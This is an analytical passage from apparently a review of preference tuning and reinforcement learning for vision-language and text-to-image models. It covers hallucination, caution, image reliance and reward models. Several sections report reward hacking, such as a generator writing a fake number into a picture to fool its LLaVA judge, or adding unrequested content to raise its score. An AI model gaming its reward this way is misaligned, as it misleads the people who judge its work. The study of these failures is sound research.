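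The small penalty for phrases without objects discourages vague filler. With this method, coverage on the COCO pictures rose from 50.5 to 69.6 percent, and the share of absent objects fell from 11.8 to 9.4 percent, so the higher score comes mostly from mentioning more objects. The formula also magnifies this gain, because at the untuned model's values a point of coverage affects the score about three times as much as a point of hallucination. Someone who relies on the descriptions might well prefer the opposite weighting. But caution cannot explain the results, since the tuned model mentions more objects and makes fewer mistakes about them. Coverage also rose on AMBER, from 64.0 to 73.2 percent, with the share of absent objects almost unchanged.

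The vision encoder stayed frozen during this training, so it produced the same vectors for a given image before and after. Those vectors must already have held enough information to identify the additional objects. Tuning changed how much of that information reached the description.

Accuracy on the yes-or-no questions rose by 3.5 points with the per-phrase method, but the tuned model also wrote a description of the picture before it answered. The untuned model gained 3.0 points when it did the same, so tuning accounts for only the remaining half point.

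DPO improved the model's descriptions but lowered its yes-or-no accuracy by 12 points. If it had improved what the model takes from a picture in general, both should have improved. The published figures do not show whether the DPO model answered "no" too often, so caution is only one possible reason for the drop.

None of these versions used human preferences. For the reinforcement learning runs, another model, Qwen3.6-27B, labeled which of 160 kinds of object were present in each of 5,000 photographs. People refined the list of objects and checked 30 pictures for each object, revising the instructions until a fresh sample contained no errors. If the labels for an object were wrong in 5 percent of pictures, they would still pass one such check about a fifth of the time. The experiment shows how a scoring rule can produce caution, and a reward model trained on people's choices would have the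 same problem if it gave one score to a whole description.

Some evidence suggests that human feedback also makes models say less. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, list AMBER results for a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 tuned with RLHF-V's human feedback. The share of descriptions that mentioned at least one absent object fell from 31.8 to 25.1 percent, but coverage also fell, from 51.9 to 46.1 percent. Among the objects the model mentioned, the share that were absent barely changed, from 6.8 to 6.3 percent. A model that only mentioned fewer objects would produce much the same pattern.

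### Does the model rely on the image?

Preference training on images can produce good benchmark scores without using the images. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, an open model with three billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs of answers in the ordinary way, then repeated the training with all the images removed. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images scored about the same as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

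DPO allows this because a model can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers by learning which answers people or judges tend to prefer for a given question, whatever the picture shows. In the motorcycle example, it could favour "no one" whenever a question mentions a rider.

Wang and colleagues added a second kind of pair that holds the answer constant and changes the image. Let $v$ be the original image and $v'$ a version with much of the visual information missing, which they made by random cropping. With $q$ for the question and $y_w$ for the preferred answer, the extra loss is

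$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid v, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid v, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid v', q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid v', q)}\right)$$

A general tendency toward certain wording raises both terms equally and cancels out. To lower this loss, the model has to make its answer depend on the image input. Another term, similar to the one in *IRIS*, discourages drops in the preferred answer's probability.

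| Version | MMHal-Bench, hallucinated answers (%) | AMBER, mentioned objects that are absent (%) | AMBER, coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | 58 | 9.8 | 75.6 |
| with DPO | 56 | 7.9 | 74.1 |
| with mDPO | 42 | 4.9 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 57 | 7.4 | 51.8 |
| with DPO | 65 | 6.5 | 55.1 |
| with mDPO | 54 | 4.4 | 52.4 |

mDPO reduced LLaVA's errors and kept its coverage, as one would expect if the model were using the image better. Bunny's coverage fell by eight points, a large enough drop that part of its improvement must come from caution, though Wang and colleagues call the drop minor. Ordinary DPO would score higher than mDPO for both models on the combined score that Long and colleagues use, because that score weights coverage so heavily.

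Domain experts also compared the two Bunny models' answers on MMHal-Bench and found mDPO's answer as good or better in 89 percent of cases. This is a human judgement, but it measures preference rather than errors, and the preferences in the training pairs came from GPT-4V. Training a model on human comparisons with the images removed would be an easy way to test how much of people's preference it can learn from the text alone.

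A later result supports the idea that the image pairs help. Long and colleagues applied both methods to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered 83.9 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly before tuning. Accuracy fell to 71.8 percent with DPO but only to 82.9 percent with mDPO, though DPO gave somewhat better descriptions.

#### Whose answers the model learns from

The source of the answers matters as well as the images. Yu, Xu and colleagues compared two ways of tuning LLaVA 1.5. In one, the model being tuned wrote both the preferred and the rejected answer. In the other, they replaced the preferred answer with the reference answer from a dataset. Both used the same DPO loss and started from the same model, which had already gone through one round of training with reference answers. That starting model mentioned an absent object in 48.7 percent of its descriptions on Object HalBench, a test based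 on COCO object labels. The share fell to 24.3 percent with reference answers and to 13.7 percent with the model's own answers. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate fell from 50 percent to 48 percent with reference answers and to 34 percent with the model's own.

They explain the difference with the reweighting formula, under which a reference answer that the model would almost never write remains improbable after tuning. They also prove that the most probable hallucinated word stays more probable than correct words when the training answers come from elsewhere. But the proof excludes the word that the training example promotes, so it does not cover the correction most likely to work. Their experiment also contradicts the strong version of the claim, since training on reference answers halved the error rate on Object HalBench. A more modest reading is that the model's own answers pair its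 frequent mistakes with alternatives it can readily produce.

Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, found the same advantage when the outside answers came from stronger models. They had LLaVA 1.5 describe a photograph several times, and a text-to-image model generated a new picture from each description. A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, listed the objects that recurred across the photograph and the generated pictures. LLaVA then wrote eight descriptions with this list as a hint, and the judge picked the most and least faithful. Nam and Jeong used DPO to train LLaVA on that pair without the hint.

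Tuning LLaVA on candidate descriptions it wrote itself with hints lowered its average across the hallucination measures from 25.2 to 3.7, where lower is better. When larger models wrote the descriptions and the rest of the procedure stayed the same, the average fell only to between 11.2 and 16.0. LLaVA's own descriptions without hints brought it down to 7.1, so the hints mattered less than which model wrote the descriptions.

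The main results leave out coverage, so these figures alone do not rule out that the model just says less. MMVP is a better test here. Like the test with two motorcycle photographs described at the start, it uses similar-looking pictures that differ in some visual detail. It has 150 pairs, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both pictures in a pair. The smaller LLaVA's score rose from 23.3 to 30.6 percent, or eleven more pairs. Giving the same hedged answer to both pictures would not have raised the score, so this is modest but direct evidence that the tuned model uses the image better.

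Models may also learn the wrong thing from unrealistic training pairs. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, trained LLaVA 1.5 on 180,000 pairs in which the rejected answers came from weakened images or contained errors inserted by a language model. Standard DPO reduced hallucination but lowered the average score on four tests of general ability. During training, the gap between preferred and rejected answers grew quickly for pairs that were easy to tell apart and slowly for subtle ones. The model may be able to recognise an inserted error from the text alone, without using the picture, though Qiu and colleagues did not test this.

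Their remedy gives the easiest pairs up to about twice the $\beta$ of the hardest. MM-RLHF used a similar rule to give more weight to clear pairs. But a higher $\beta$ also makes the loss on a pair flatten out after a smaller change in the model, so later in training the same rule stops the model from drifting further on easy pairs.

#### Reasoning can weaken the link to the image

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them to do so with reinforcement learning or worked examples. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which does not reason this way. The reasoning models hallucinated more on the AMBER benchmark. Their attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, were also lower for the image and higher for text on 300 COCO pictures.

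The answer usually contained a hallucination when the reasoning did, and almost never when it didn't. A long chain of reasoning gives the model more of its own text to build on, so if it invents a rider in the second sentence, it can treat that rider as fact in the tenth. Fang and colleagues removed the least informative tenth of the tokens from the models' chains of reasoning and trained the models on the shortened chains. This alone reduced hallucinations, though it added no new information about any picture. Reinforcement learning on answers therefore does not by itself make a model rely more on the image.

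### New knowledge or knowledge already there?

A tuned model can answer correctly where the untuned model failed because it has learned something new, or because it now expresses what it had already learned. One way to distinguish the two is to let the untuned model try many times. A model that answers a question correctly 2 percent of the time has a 48 percent chance of being right at least once in 32 attempts. This works for questions like the name of an airport but is useless for yes-or-no questions, which almost any model will get right at least once by luck.

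Another method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the right answer from the network's internal activations. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, used probes on a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL before, during and after reinforcement learning. The training rewarded the model for success in four visual games. Its success rate in FrozenLake, where it has to cross a grid without falling into holes, rose from 16 to 78 percent. The team then asked separate questions about still images, such as how many holes a map contains. Accuracy on these questions rose in all four games, by up to about 11 percentage points, although the training had never rewarded such answers. Supervised training on 2,400 expert games per environment brought no improvement.

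Before any training, the model counted the holes correctly only 29 percent of the time, but a probe on a middle layer of its language part predicted the number correctly 81 percent of the time. The model therefore already held most of the information it needed but failed to express it in its answers. The probe on that layer reached 92 percent after training, while a probe on the vision encoder's output stayed between 66 and 69 percent throughout.

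The encoder probe scored lower because the information was harder for a small classifier to extract, which is a limit of the method. The language layers receive the picture only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must contain at least as much information about it as the later layers do. A flat score on the encoder means that the holes did not become easier to read out there. Zhang, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder's representations may still have changed.

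They also added a constant to the untrained model's attention scores for all image tokens in the later half of the language layers, without changing its parameters. Accuracy on counting holes rose from 28.9 to 33.9 percent, and accuracy in the other three games rose by 1.1 to 2.9 points. Adding the constant to text tokens instead lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. These are small gains on small tests, and the improvement in hole counting appears to be nine questions out of about 180. For a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, an attention bias raised accuracy from 42.2 to 53.3 percent, slightly more than reinforcement learning did (51.9 percent). If such a simple adjustment can match training on this task, the training can't have needed to add much visual knowledge.

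This change is the opposite of what Fang and colleagues found in reasoning models, probably because the tasks differ. In three of the games, training capped each response at between 200 and 512 tokens, and a model that ignored the grid would lose. A model that writes long solutions to mathematics problems can earn its reward while relying much less on the picture. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) also reports that common reinforcement learning objectives affect visual attention only indirectly, and proposes training the model so that the attention in its weaker attempts matches that in the best attempt in their group.

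#### Evidence for a real change in seeing

Other experiments suggest that training can improve perception itself. *Position* (2025), a paper about the limits of models that encode a picture before they reason about it, trained different parts of a model separately. On three tests, training only the vision encoder raised first-attempt accuracy to between 87 and 94 percent. Training only the language part left it below 1 percent, and accuracy never exceeded 14 percent with 32 attempts. More attempts could not make up for this because the encoder's output lacked the required detail. With reinforcement learning, too, training the vision part alone did about as well as training the whole model.

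This fits with the FrozenLake results if the two sets of tasks have different bottlenecks. The activations of the language layers already contained the number of holes, so the model only had to use that information better. When the encoder loses a detail, as with the blurred lettering on the café menu, only a change to the encoder or a sharper input can recover it. *Perception or Reasoning?* measured such bottlenecks by counting how many of a model's errors disappear with more accurate visual information and how many disappear with a stronger reasoner. It tested four models on 17 benchmarks and found that perception could limit one model on the same benchmark where reasoning limited another.

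There is also evidence that preference training can improve the encoder. According to Zhang, Liao and colleagues' summary, *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* found that DPO gave stronger and more localised visual representations than supervised fine-tuning. Nam and Jeong allowed their DPO training to update LLaVA's encoder, then froze it and tested it without the language model. Given eight examples of each ImageNet category, the encoder's accuracy in recognising the categories rose from 59.3 to 60.0 percent, and its score for labelling the regions of a picture rose from 34.7 to 35.9 percent. All ten measurements rose, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. Three of them are weak evidence because they come from a two-way classification task on which both encoders scored near 50 percent, about what guessing would give. The other seven suggest a real but slight improvement, far too small to explain the large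 fall in hallucinations.

*Perception-R1* (2025) applied GRPO with rule-based rewards to tasks such as counting and locating objects. Its model scored 31.9 percent on COCO's object detection test, which measures how well a model finds objects and draws boxes around them. The paper presents this as the first time a general image-to-text model had reached that level. Drawing better boxes requires more precise use of the picture, but a model that writes boxes as text also has to learn the format and how many objects to list. The score alone therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better perception.

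Several other claims of better perception leave the same question open. *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools* (2025) trained models to use external visual tools, and their scores on CV-Bench, a test of visual skills, rose by roughly 9 to 10 percent. The paper attributes the gains to latent capabilities that reinforcement learning unlocks, although the tools also supply information. *Perception Before Reasoning* (2025) trains perception in a separate stage before reasoning. It illustrates the improvement with selected before-and-after answers, which can't show how often the model improved.

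*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested vision, reasoning and the connection between them separately at successive stages of training. Overall benchmark scores rose from stage to stage, but vision and reasoning did not improve steadily. A higher overall score could come from better visual representations, more attention to visual evidence already available, or stronger reasoning about the same visual information.

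Most of these experiments used rewards from games, rules or other models, so they show what the training methods can do but not how much human judgements contribute. They also concern details that are visible in the picture. Naming the Houston airport is different, because better attention to the image would help only if something in the terminal identified it. Reinforcement learning could make a model more likely to give a name it had learned in pretraining. It could teach a name the model had never associated with the place only if the model first produced that name by chance and someone who knew the airport rewarded it.

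## Does tuning change what the model shows?

A text-to-image model can't hedge. If the prompt asks for four tigers, it has to draw some number of tigers, and anyone can count them. Caution explained part of the improvement in image-to-text models, but for text-to-image models the main rival explanation is appearance. People may prefer a tuned model's pictures because they match the prompt better or because they look better, and overall preference votes don't show which. The 2023 experiment by Lee and colleagues is old but still useful because its raters judged the two qualities separately.

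### Colours, counts and backgrounds

Lee and colleagues built about 2,700 prompts from 25 objects, nine colours, eight backgrounds and the numbers one to six. Some prompts specified a single property, such as a green dog, and others combined several, such as two blue dogs in the forest. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated up to 60 pictures for each prompt, 27,528 in total. Labellers saw three pictures for the same prompt at a time and marked each good or bad, depending on whether it matched the prompt. They could skip hard cases.

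| What the prompt specified | Pictures | Good (%) | Bad (%) | Skipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 6,480 | 34.4 | 61.0 | 4.6 |
| Colour | 3,480 | 70.4 | 20.8 | 8.8 |
| Background | 2,400 | 66.9 | 33.1 | 0.0 |
| A combination | 15,168 | 35.8 | 59.9 | 4.3 |

Labellers accepted pictures for combined prompts about as often as pictures for prompts that gave only a number. This suggests that counting was the main obstacle in the combined prompts too.

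The team then trained a small network to predict the labels from CLIP's vectors for the picture and the prompt. With $y$ equal to 1 for a good picture and 0 for a bad one, the main loss is the squared error of the predicted reward $r$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - r(x, c))^2\right]$$

where $x$ is the picture and $c$ the prompt. This loss leaves a shortcut open. Colour prompts usually led to good pictures and number prompts to bad ones, so the network could reduce its error by scoring the type of prompt and ignoring the picture.

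An extra loss, which Lee and colleagues call prompt classification, works against this. For each picture that labellers had accepted, a simple rule produced altered prompts. A picture accepted as a red dog, for example, would also get the prompts "blue dog" and "green dog". The network then had to pick out the original prompt by giving it the highest reward:

$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x, c)/T}}{\sum_j e^{r(x, c_j)/T}}$$

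The sum runs over the original prompt and the altered ones, and $T$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. A network that ignored the picture would have no basis for preferring "red dog" to "blue dog". The extra loss needs no new human labels, since one accepted picture supplies several pairings known to be wrong.

The finished reward function predicted people's choices between two pictures more accurately than the untuned CLIP score. It predicted about 80 percent of choices correctly on prompts with objects missing from the labelled data. Prompt classification improved its accuracy whether or not the objects appeared in that data. Halving the number of labelled pictures per prompt reduced its accuracy.

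The team tuned Stable Diffusion with the reward-weighted training described earlier, in which pictures with higher rewards count for more. They used the labelled pictures and 16,000 others scored only by the reward function. They also continued ordinary training on 625,000 web images to keep the model from overfitting to its own outputs. An automatic aesthetic predictor had selected those web images, so some of the aesthetic preferences in the training did not come from the labellers.

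#### What people thought of the results

The main test used 120 prompts, half with objects missing from the labelled data. For each prompt, nine raters compared a set of pictures from the tuned model with a set from the original, without knowing which was which. In half the comparisons, at least seven of the nine said the tuned model's pictures matched the prompt better. The team reports an improvement of "up to 47%", presumably by subtracting the roughly 3 percent of comparisons that the original model won by the same standard. The original did slightly better on image quality, winning 15 percent of comparisons to the tuned model's 10 percent.

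This combination is good evidence that the feedback improved the match with the prompt. If raters had just voted for the more attractive pictures, the tuned model would not have won so clearly on one question while losing narrowly on the other. But the vote covers colours, counts and backgrounds together, so a set of pictures could win by getting the colour right even if the number was wrong. In sample pictures of three, four and five wolves, the tuned model's counts were still sometimes wrong.

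The team also measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. A lower FID means the two are closer.

| Version | FID | Average reward on the test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Tuned on human-labelled pictures only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| With the unlabelled pictures added | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| With the web images added as well | 16.76 | 0.79 |

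Tuning on the human-labelled pictures alone nearly doubled the distance between the model's images and real photographs. Tuning on the full mixture removed almost four fifths of that increase, and the web images contributed to this without lowering the reward. Most of the increase therefore came from training on a narrow set of pictures and was not necessary for matching the prompt more closely.

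As a side effect of tuning, the model sometimes oversaturated colours, duplicated objects or drew less varied pictures for the same prompt. Lee and colleagues think it learned the saturated colours from similar pictures that had scored well in the training data. Labellers judged only whether a picture matched its prompt, so they had no reason to reject a garish picture of two green dogs if the prompt asked for that.

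#### Selecting pictures without tuning

The untuned model could already draw many of the right pictures. The team generated 16 pictures per prompt and kept the four with the highest rewards. These matched the prompt better than four random pictures in 46 percent of comparisons, again by at least seven votes to two, and image quality did not drop. At the 34 percent acceptance rate for number prompts, 16 pictures would include about five good ones on average, so a reliable reward function could usually pick four good ones.

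In a direct comparison, the tuned model's pictures matched the prompt better in 20 percent of cases, and the pictures chosen by selection matched better in 10 percent. Selection produced the better-looking picture in 20 percent of cases and the tuned model in only 3 percent. Most of the improvement in accuracy thus seems to come from the information in the human labels about which pictures are right. Tuning added a little to this and avoided the need to generate four pictures for every one shown, but it made the pictures look worse.

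### Ranking pictures on everything at once

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collected human judgements on 8,878 prompts that people had typed into an image generator. Real users rarely ask for something as simple as two blue dogs in a forest. One prompt in the paper asks for landscape photography with mountains, a small lake, fog, sunrays, golden hour and "high quality". Looking good is part of matching a prompt like this, because the user has asked for beauty.

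Annotators rated each picture for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the pictures for each prompt by overall preference, which gave 136,892 pairs. The reward model, also called ImageReward, learned from these overall rankings, so its single score combines all three qualities. On test prompts it agreed with human choices 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for the CLIP score and 57.4 percent for an aesthetic predictor. Two annotators agreed with each other only about 65 percent of the time, so the model had little room to do better.

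ImageReward is good at choosing pictures. When it picked the best ones from groups of up to 64, people preferred its picks to random ones 77 percent of the time and to CLIP's picks 69 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues also used it to tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four methods, and had people rank the results on 466 real user prompts and 90 that researchers had designed to be difficult. The table gives the share of comparisons each tuned model won against the original.

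| Tuning method | Real user prompts (%) | Designed prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL (gradient through the reward model) | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| Labelling bad training pictures as "weird" | 55.2 | 51.7 |
| RAFT (training on high-reward pictures), one round | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0 | 26.2 |
| Reward-weighted training | 39.5 | 43.3 |

Xu and colleagues' method, ReFL, won about three in five comparisons. This is a larger effect than it sounds because raters often disagree. If every pair were equally hard to judge and two raters agreed 65 percent of the time, a model whose picture most raters preferred in every pair would still win only about 78 percent of individual votes. But the raters ranked the pictures on overall preference, so we cannot tell from the win rate how much of ReFL's advantage came from matching the prompt better and how much from looking better.

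Reward-weighted training, which had worked for Lee and colleagues, made the model worse here. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and so never entirely cancel the influence of bad pictures. With difficult prompts from real users, even the best generated pictures may be poor, and the model still trains on them. The two results are compatible because the experiments used different prompts and rewards. Lee and colleagues used short prompts and a reward for matching them, while Xu and colleagues used long prompts full of style words and a reward for overall preference.

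People chose RAFT's pictures half the time after one round of training, 31 percent of the time after two and 21 percent after three. Xu and colleagues attribute this decline to overfitting.

The choice of prompts can change which model ranks first. On real user prompts, both people and ImageReward ranked Openjourney, a popular open model, first among six generators and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 third. On captions of ordinary photographs, ImageReward ranked DALL-E 2 first by a wide margin and Openjourney third. A preference score on one kind of prompt is therefore a poor predictor of how faithfully a model follows another kind.

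### Rewards for beauty, for matching and for counting

Black, Janner and colleagues introduced DDPO in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several rewards separately, which makes it easier to see how each reward changes the pictures.

One reward was an aesthetic predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings of images. Most of the highest-rated images were artworks. The prompts were the names of 45 common animals. Before tuning, the model drew natural-looking animals, and afterwards it produced artistic drawings. For the prompt "wolf", the average predicted rating rose from 5.95 to 6.63 on a scale of 1 to 10. A drawing of a wolf fits that prompt as well as a photograph does, so this human feedback changed the style and created no incentive to change the facts. The higher ratings carried over to animals that were not in the training prompts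 and, to a lesser degree, to household objects such as toasters.

Another reward measured how well each picture matched its prompt, but without human raters. LLaVA, the image-to-text model from earlier sections, described the picture, and an automatic measure scored how close the description was in meaning to the prompt. The prompts put the same 45 animals in three unlikely situations: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. The sample pictures clearly follow the prompts more closely as training goes on. The numerical gain is harder to interpret, because small changes in this measure can correspond to large differences in relevance.

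Before tuning, the model never managed to draw a dolphin riding a bike. Training on that prompt alone would probably have taught it nothing, because no attempt would have earned a useful reward. The model improved because it also trained on other animals and activities, and what it learned from them carried over through the network parameters that all prompts share. The tuned model was also better at drawing an activity it had not trained on, taking an exam.

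Nearly all of these pictures also became more like cartoons, although style was not part of the reward. Black and colleagues suggest this happened either because web images of animals doing human activities are mostly cartoons or because LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily. If the second explanation is right, a reward meant to measure only accuracy also rewarded a style.

Counting went wrong in a more obvious way. The team tried prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, again using LLaVA to compute the reward. The model learned to write something like the requested number in the picture, and this text misled LLaVA into giving a higher reward even when the number of animals was wrong. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". Judged by the reward alone, the model would have seemed to be learning to count.

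#### Four prompts and two scores

In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion using ImageReward's scores. They compared reinforcement learning, in which ImageReward scores new pictures as the model produces them, with supervised training on a fixed set of pictures from the original model. They report that reinforcement learning generally did better on image quality and the match with the prompt. They attribute the oversaturated colours in earlier work by Lee and colleagues to training on a fixed set. They also found that a penalty for moving away from the original model reduced this problem in supervised training too.

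Fan and colleagues mainly used four prompts, each testing one skill: a green rabbit for colour, four wolves in the park for counting, a dog and a cat for combining objects, and a dog on the moon for location. They mostly trained a separate model for each prompt. A model tuned only on the wolf prompt can get a high reward by learning that one scene, so success would not show that it could draw four of anything else.

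Black and colleagues repeated the test with a single model for all four prompts and no KL penalty. Their version scored higher than DPOK on ImageReward, which both teams had used for training, and on an aesthetic predictor that neither team had trained on. On the wolf prompt, the aesthetic score began to fall before the model had used 25,000 reward scores, an early sign that it was exploiting ImageReward. Neither score measures the number of wolves, so a higher ImageReward score could mean that more pictures had exactly four wolves, or that the wolves looked more convincing but were still the wrong number.

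### Learning from pairs and groups

Diffusion-DPO trains directly on people's choices between two pictures. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) calls it a simple and effective baseline. The method has no separate reward model for the generator to exploit, so it avoids the failure with the turtles. But those choices still reflect both accuracy and appearance. If the preferred picture has the right number of tigers and also warmer light, training pushes the model towards both.

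The loss may even give more weight to lighting than to the number of tigers, because it compares how well the network removes noise from each whole picture. A change in lighting affects nearly every part of a picture, while a missing tiger may affect only a corner. A developer could reduce this problem by choosing pairs that differ in the number of tigers but otherwise look alike.

Two teams reported further gains in 2025 with successor methods. Li, Xu and colleagues reversed the direction of the KL divergence and report the best PickScore in every comparison they ran. Wu and colleagues drop the rejected pictures and train on pictures that people are likely to prefer, contrasting them with the model's own current output. The resulting pictures scored higher on PickScore than those of earlier methods more than 70 percent of the time. Both teams also report that people preferred their results.

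PickScore is a weak basis for such claims. On the hard pairs from recent generators described earlier, its ranking differed from people's 41 percent of the time. If it differed as often here, people could prefer the new method's pictures in as few as 29 percent of cases and PickScore would still rate them higher in 70 percent. The uncertainty is probably smaller than that, because those test pairs excluded easy cases and the human evaluations point in the same direction as PickScore. Even a genuine gain in PickScore would not show what had improved, because in the RichHF-18K ratings the score correlated only weakly with how well pictures matched the prompt and hardly at all with how plausible they were.

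Reinforcement learning for flow models depends on the randomness that *Flow-GRPO* (2025) adds to each step. Reducing that randomness made training much less efficient.

Like DDPO, this kind of training needs only a number for each finished picture, so the number can come from a rule rather than a model of human preference. For counting, an object detector can count the tigers, and the rule gives a reward of 1 if there are four. For spatial relations, the rule can check whether the detector's box around the dog is to the left of its box around the cat. For lettering, a text-recognition program can read the sign and compare it with the requested words. If the prompt asks for a sign that reads "Roly's Café", a sign with one wrong character out of eleven could still earn a partial reward of 0.91.

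A gain on such a test is much stronger evidence of correctness than a gain in PickScore. It isn't evidence about human feedback, though, because people decided only what to check and didn't judge the pictures. The rule also depends on its detector. If the detector missed tigers partly hidden behind others, the rule would reward pictures in which the tigers stand apart, and a model trained and tested with that detector would look better at counting than it is. Having people count the tigers in a sample of the pictures would reveal this.

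### Changing which existing pictures people see

Taste is easier to isolate in image search, because the search model does not draw anything. It returns the stored pictures whose vectors are closest to the query's vector. In *Aligning Vision Models with Human Aesthetics in Retrieval*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024) tuned several such models to return more attractive pictures.

The team derived its training preferences from model scores rather than directly from people. GPT-3.5 wrote 80,000 search queries and expanded each one with visual details. A search model retrieved 400 pictures for each expanded query, and existing models scored them for aesthetics and relevance. The team arranged 25 of the pictures in a five-by-five grid, with aesthetic quality varying along the rows and relevance along the columns. Each row and each column gives ten pairs, or 100 per query, and the team trained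 the search model on these pairs with a version of DPO.

People supplied the judgements for the test. For each of 150 queries, the team gathered two groups of five pictures from several search engines and collected 30 votes on which group was more accurate and which was more attractive. A search model passes a query if it gives a higher average similarity score to the group most people chose. Queries with stronger agreement count for more, so a vote of 24 to 6 has a weight of 0.6 and an even split has a weight of 0.

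| Search model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Attractiveness before (%) | Attractiveness after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 68.1 | 73.1 | 62.1 | 71.7 |
| DataComp | 71.8 | 74.4 | 62.7 | 71.9 |
| The team's own model | 66.2 | 71.7 | 59.4 | 67.6 |

After tuning, the models' agreement with people rose by 8 to 10 points on attractiveness and by 3 to 6 points on accuracy. The higher agreement on accuracy may not mean that the models got better at finding what a query describes, because their scores changed by between −1.5 and +0.3 points on two standard tests of whether a search finds the one picture that belongs to a caption. People may tend to judge the more attractive group of pictures as the more accurate one, or the visual details that GPT-3.5 added to the training queries may have helped with vague requests.

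People also compared the search results of the team's own model before and after tuning. The tuned version won or tied on attractiveness for 74.7 percent of queries and on accuracy for 65.3 percent. Because these figures include ties, the tuned version may not have won on accuracy more often than it lost.

The tuning in this experiment changed which pictures people would see first. It could not change how accurately any picture showed the world, because all of them already existed. A search for a sofa could return a picture of a brighter, tidier room and be just as correct, but the result would slightly mislead someone who wanted to know what sofas usually look like.

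Much of this shift did not require tuning. When GPT-3.5 added a list of visual details to each test query, the untuned model's attractiveness score rose from 59.4 to 72.4 percent, more than tuning had achieved. Repeating the query several times, without adding details, raised the score from 59.4 to 65.7 percent.

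## When does the model learn what raters like instead of what is true?

The search models in that experiment returned more attractive pictures because their developers had chosen attractiveness as a goal. A model can also acquire this preference without anyone intending it. A reward model learns to predict approval, so it gives higher scores to outputs with any feature that went with approval in its training data, such as gloss, length or a confident tone. This probably explains both the longer answers of LLaVA-RLHF and the oversaturated colours in the 2023 Stable Diffusion experiment.

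Tuning reweights outputs exponentially, so a mild preference among raters can come to shape nearly every output. If people choose the glossier of two equally correct pictures 60 percent of the time, tuning at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the share of glossy pictures from 20 percent to about 94 percent.

The reward model's score can diverge from the truth for two reasons. The reward model may mispredict people's ratings because the tuned model makes pictures unlike any that raters judged. Or it may predict the ratings well, but people approve of something other than correctness. A more accurate reward model would help only in the first case.

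### Rising scores and worse pictures

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect stand-in for a goal until performance on the goal gets worse. Each image reward measures only some aspects of quality, so a generator can raise its score while neglecting the others.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that when HPSv2 scored the generator's pictures, the score kept rising throughout training, but the pictures became severely oversaturated around step 160. When UnifiedReward supplied the score, the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. Both reward models had learned from human choices but pushed the generator towards different looks, so at least one look must come from a quirk of its reward model.

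*Pref-GRPO* attributes the deterioration of pictures during training to GRPO's rescaling, which magnifies tiny score differences between similar pictures. As this explanation predicts, pictures deteriorated sooner in training with HPSv2, whose scores vary less within a group than UnifiedReward's. The paper instead scores each picture by the share of comparisons it wins against others in its group, which made training much more stable. But if the judge consistently prefers glossier pictures, even slightly, the glossier picture will still win every comparison.

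Reward hacking can also add things to a picture. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), the prompt was for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. A generator tuned on HPSv3 added a person who wasn't in the prompt and still got a high score. *AutoRubric-T2I* instead scores pictures against explicit criteria, so that visual appeal can't hide a missing detail. This requires a person or model to write good criteria and check each picture against them.

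#### Stopping early and staying close

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the pictures get worse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that this leaves the cause in place. Stopping early also requires someone to look at the pictures, because the reward doesn't show when they get worse. In the HPSv2 run, the score was still rising when quality collapsed.

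Some damage happens before the collapse. Lee, Kim and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a predictor of aesthetic ratings and took the DDPO and DRaFT models from the last checkpoint before over-optimisation. Variety in the table is the average perceptual distance between pictures. ImageReward, which was not used in training, is an outside check that takes the prompt into account. DAV, their own method, alternates search and tuning.

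| Version | Aesthetic reward | Variety | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

Both early-stopped models lost more than a quarter of their variety. Their lower ImageReward scores are less certain, since the standard deviations were 1.01 for DDPO and 0.64 for DRaFT. All three measures are also scores given by models, so they can't show what people would have thought of the pictures.

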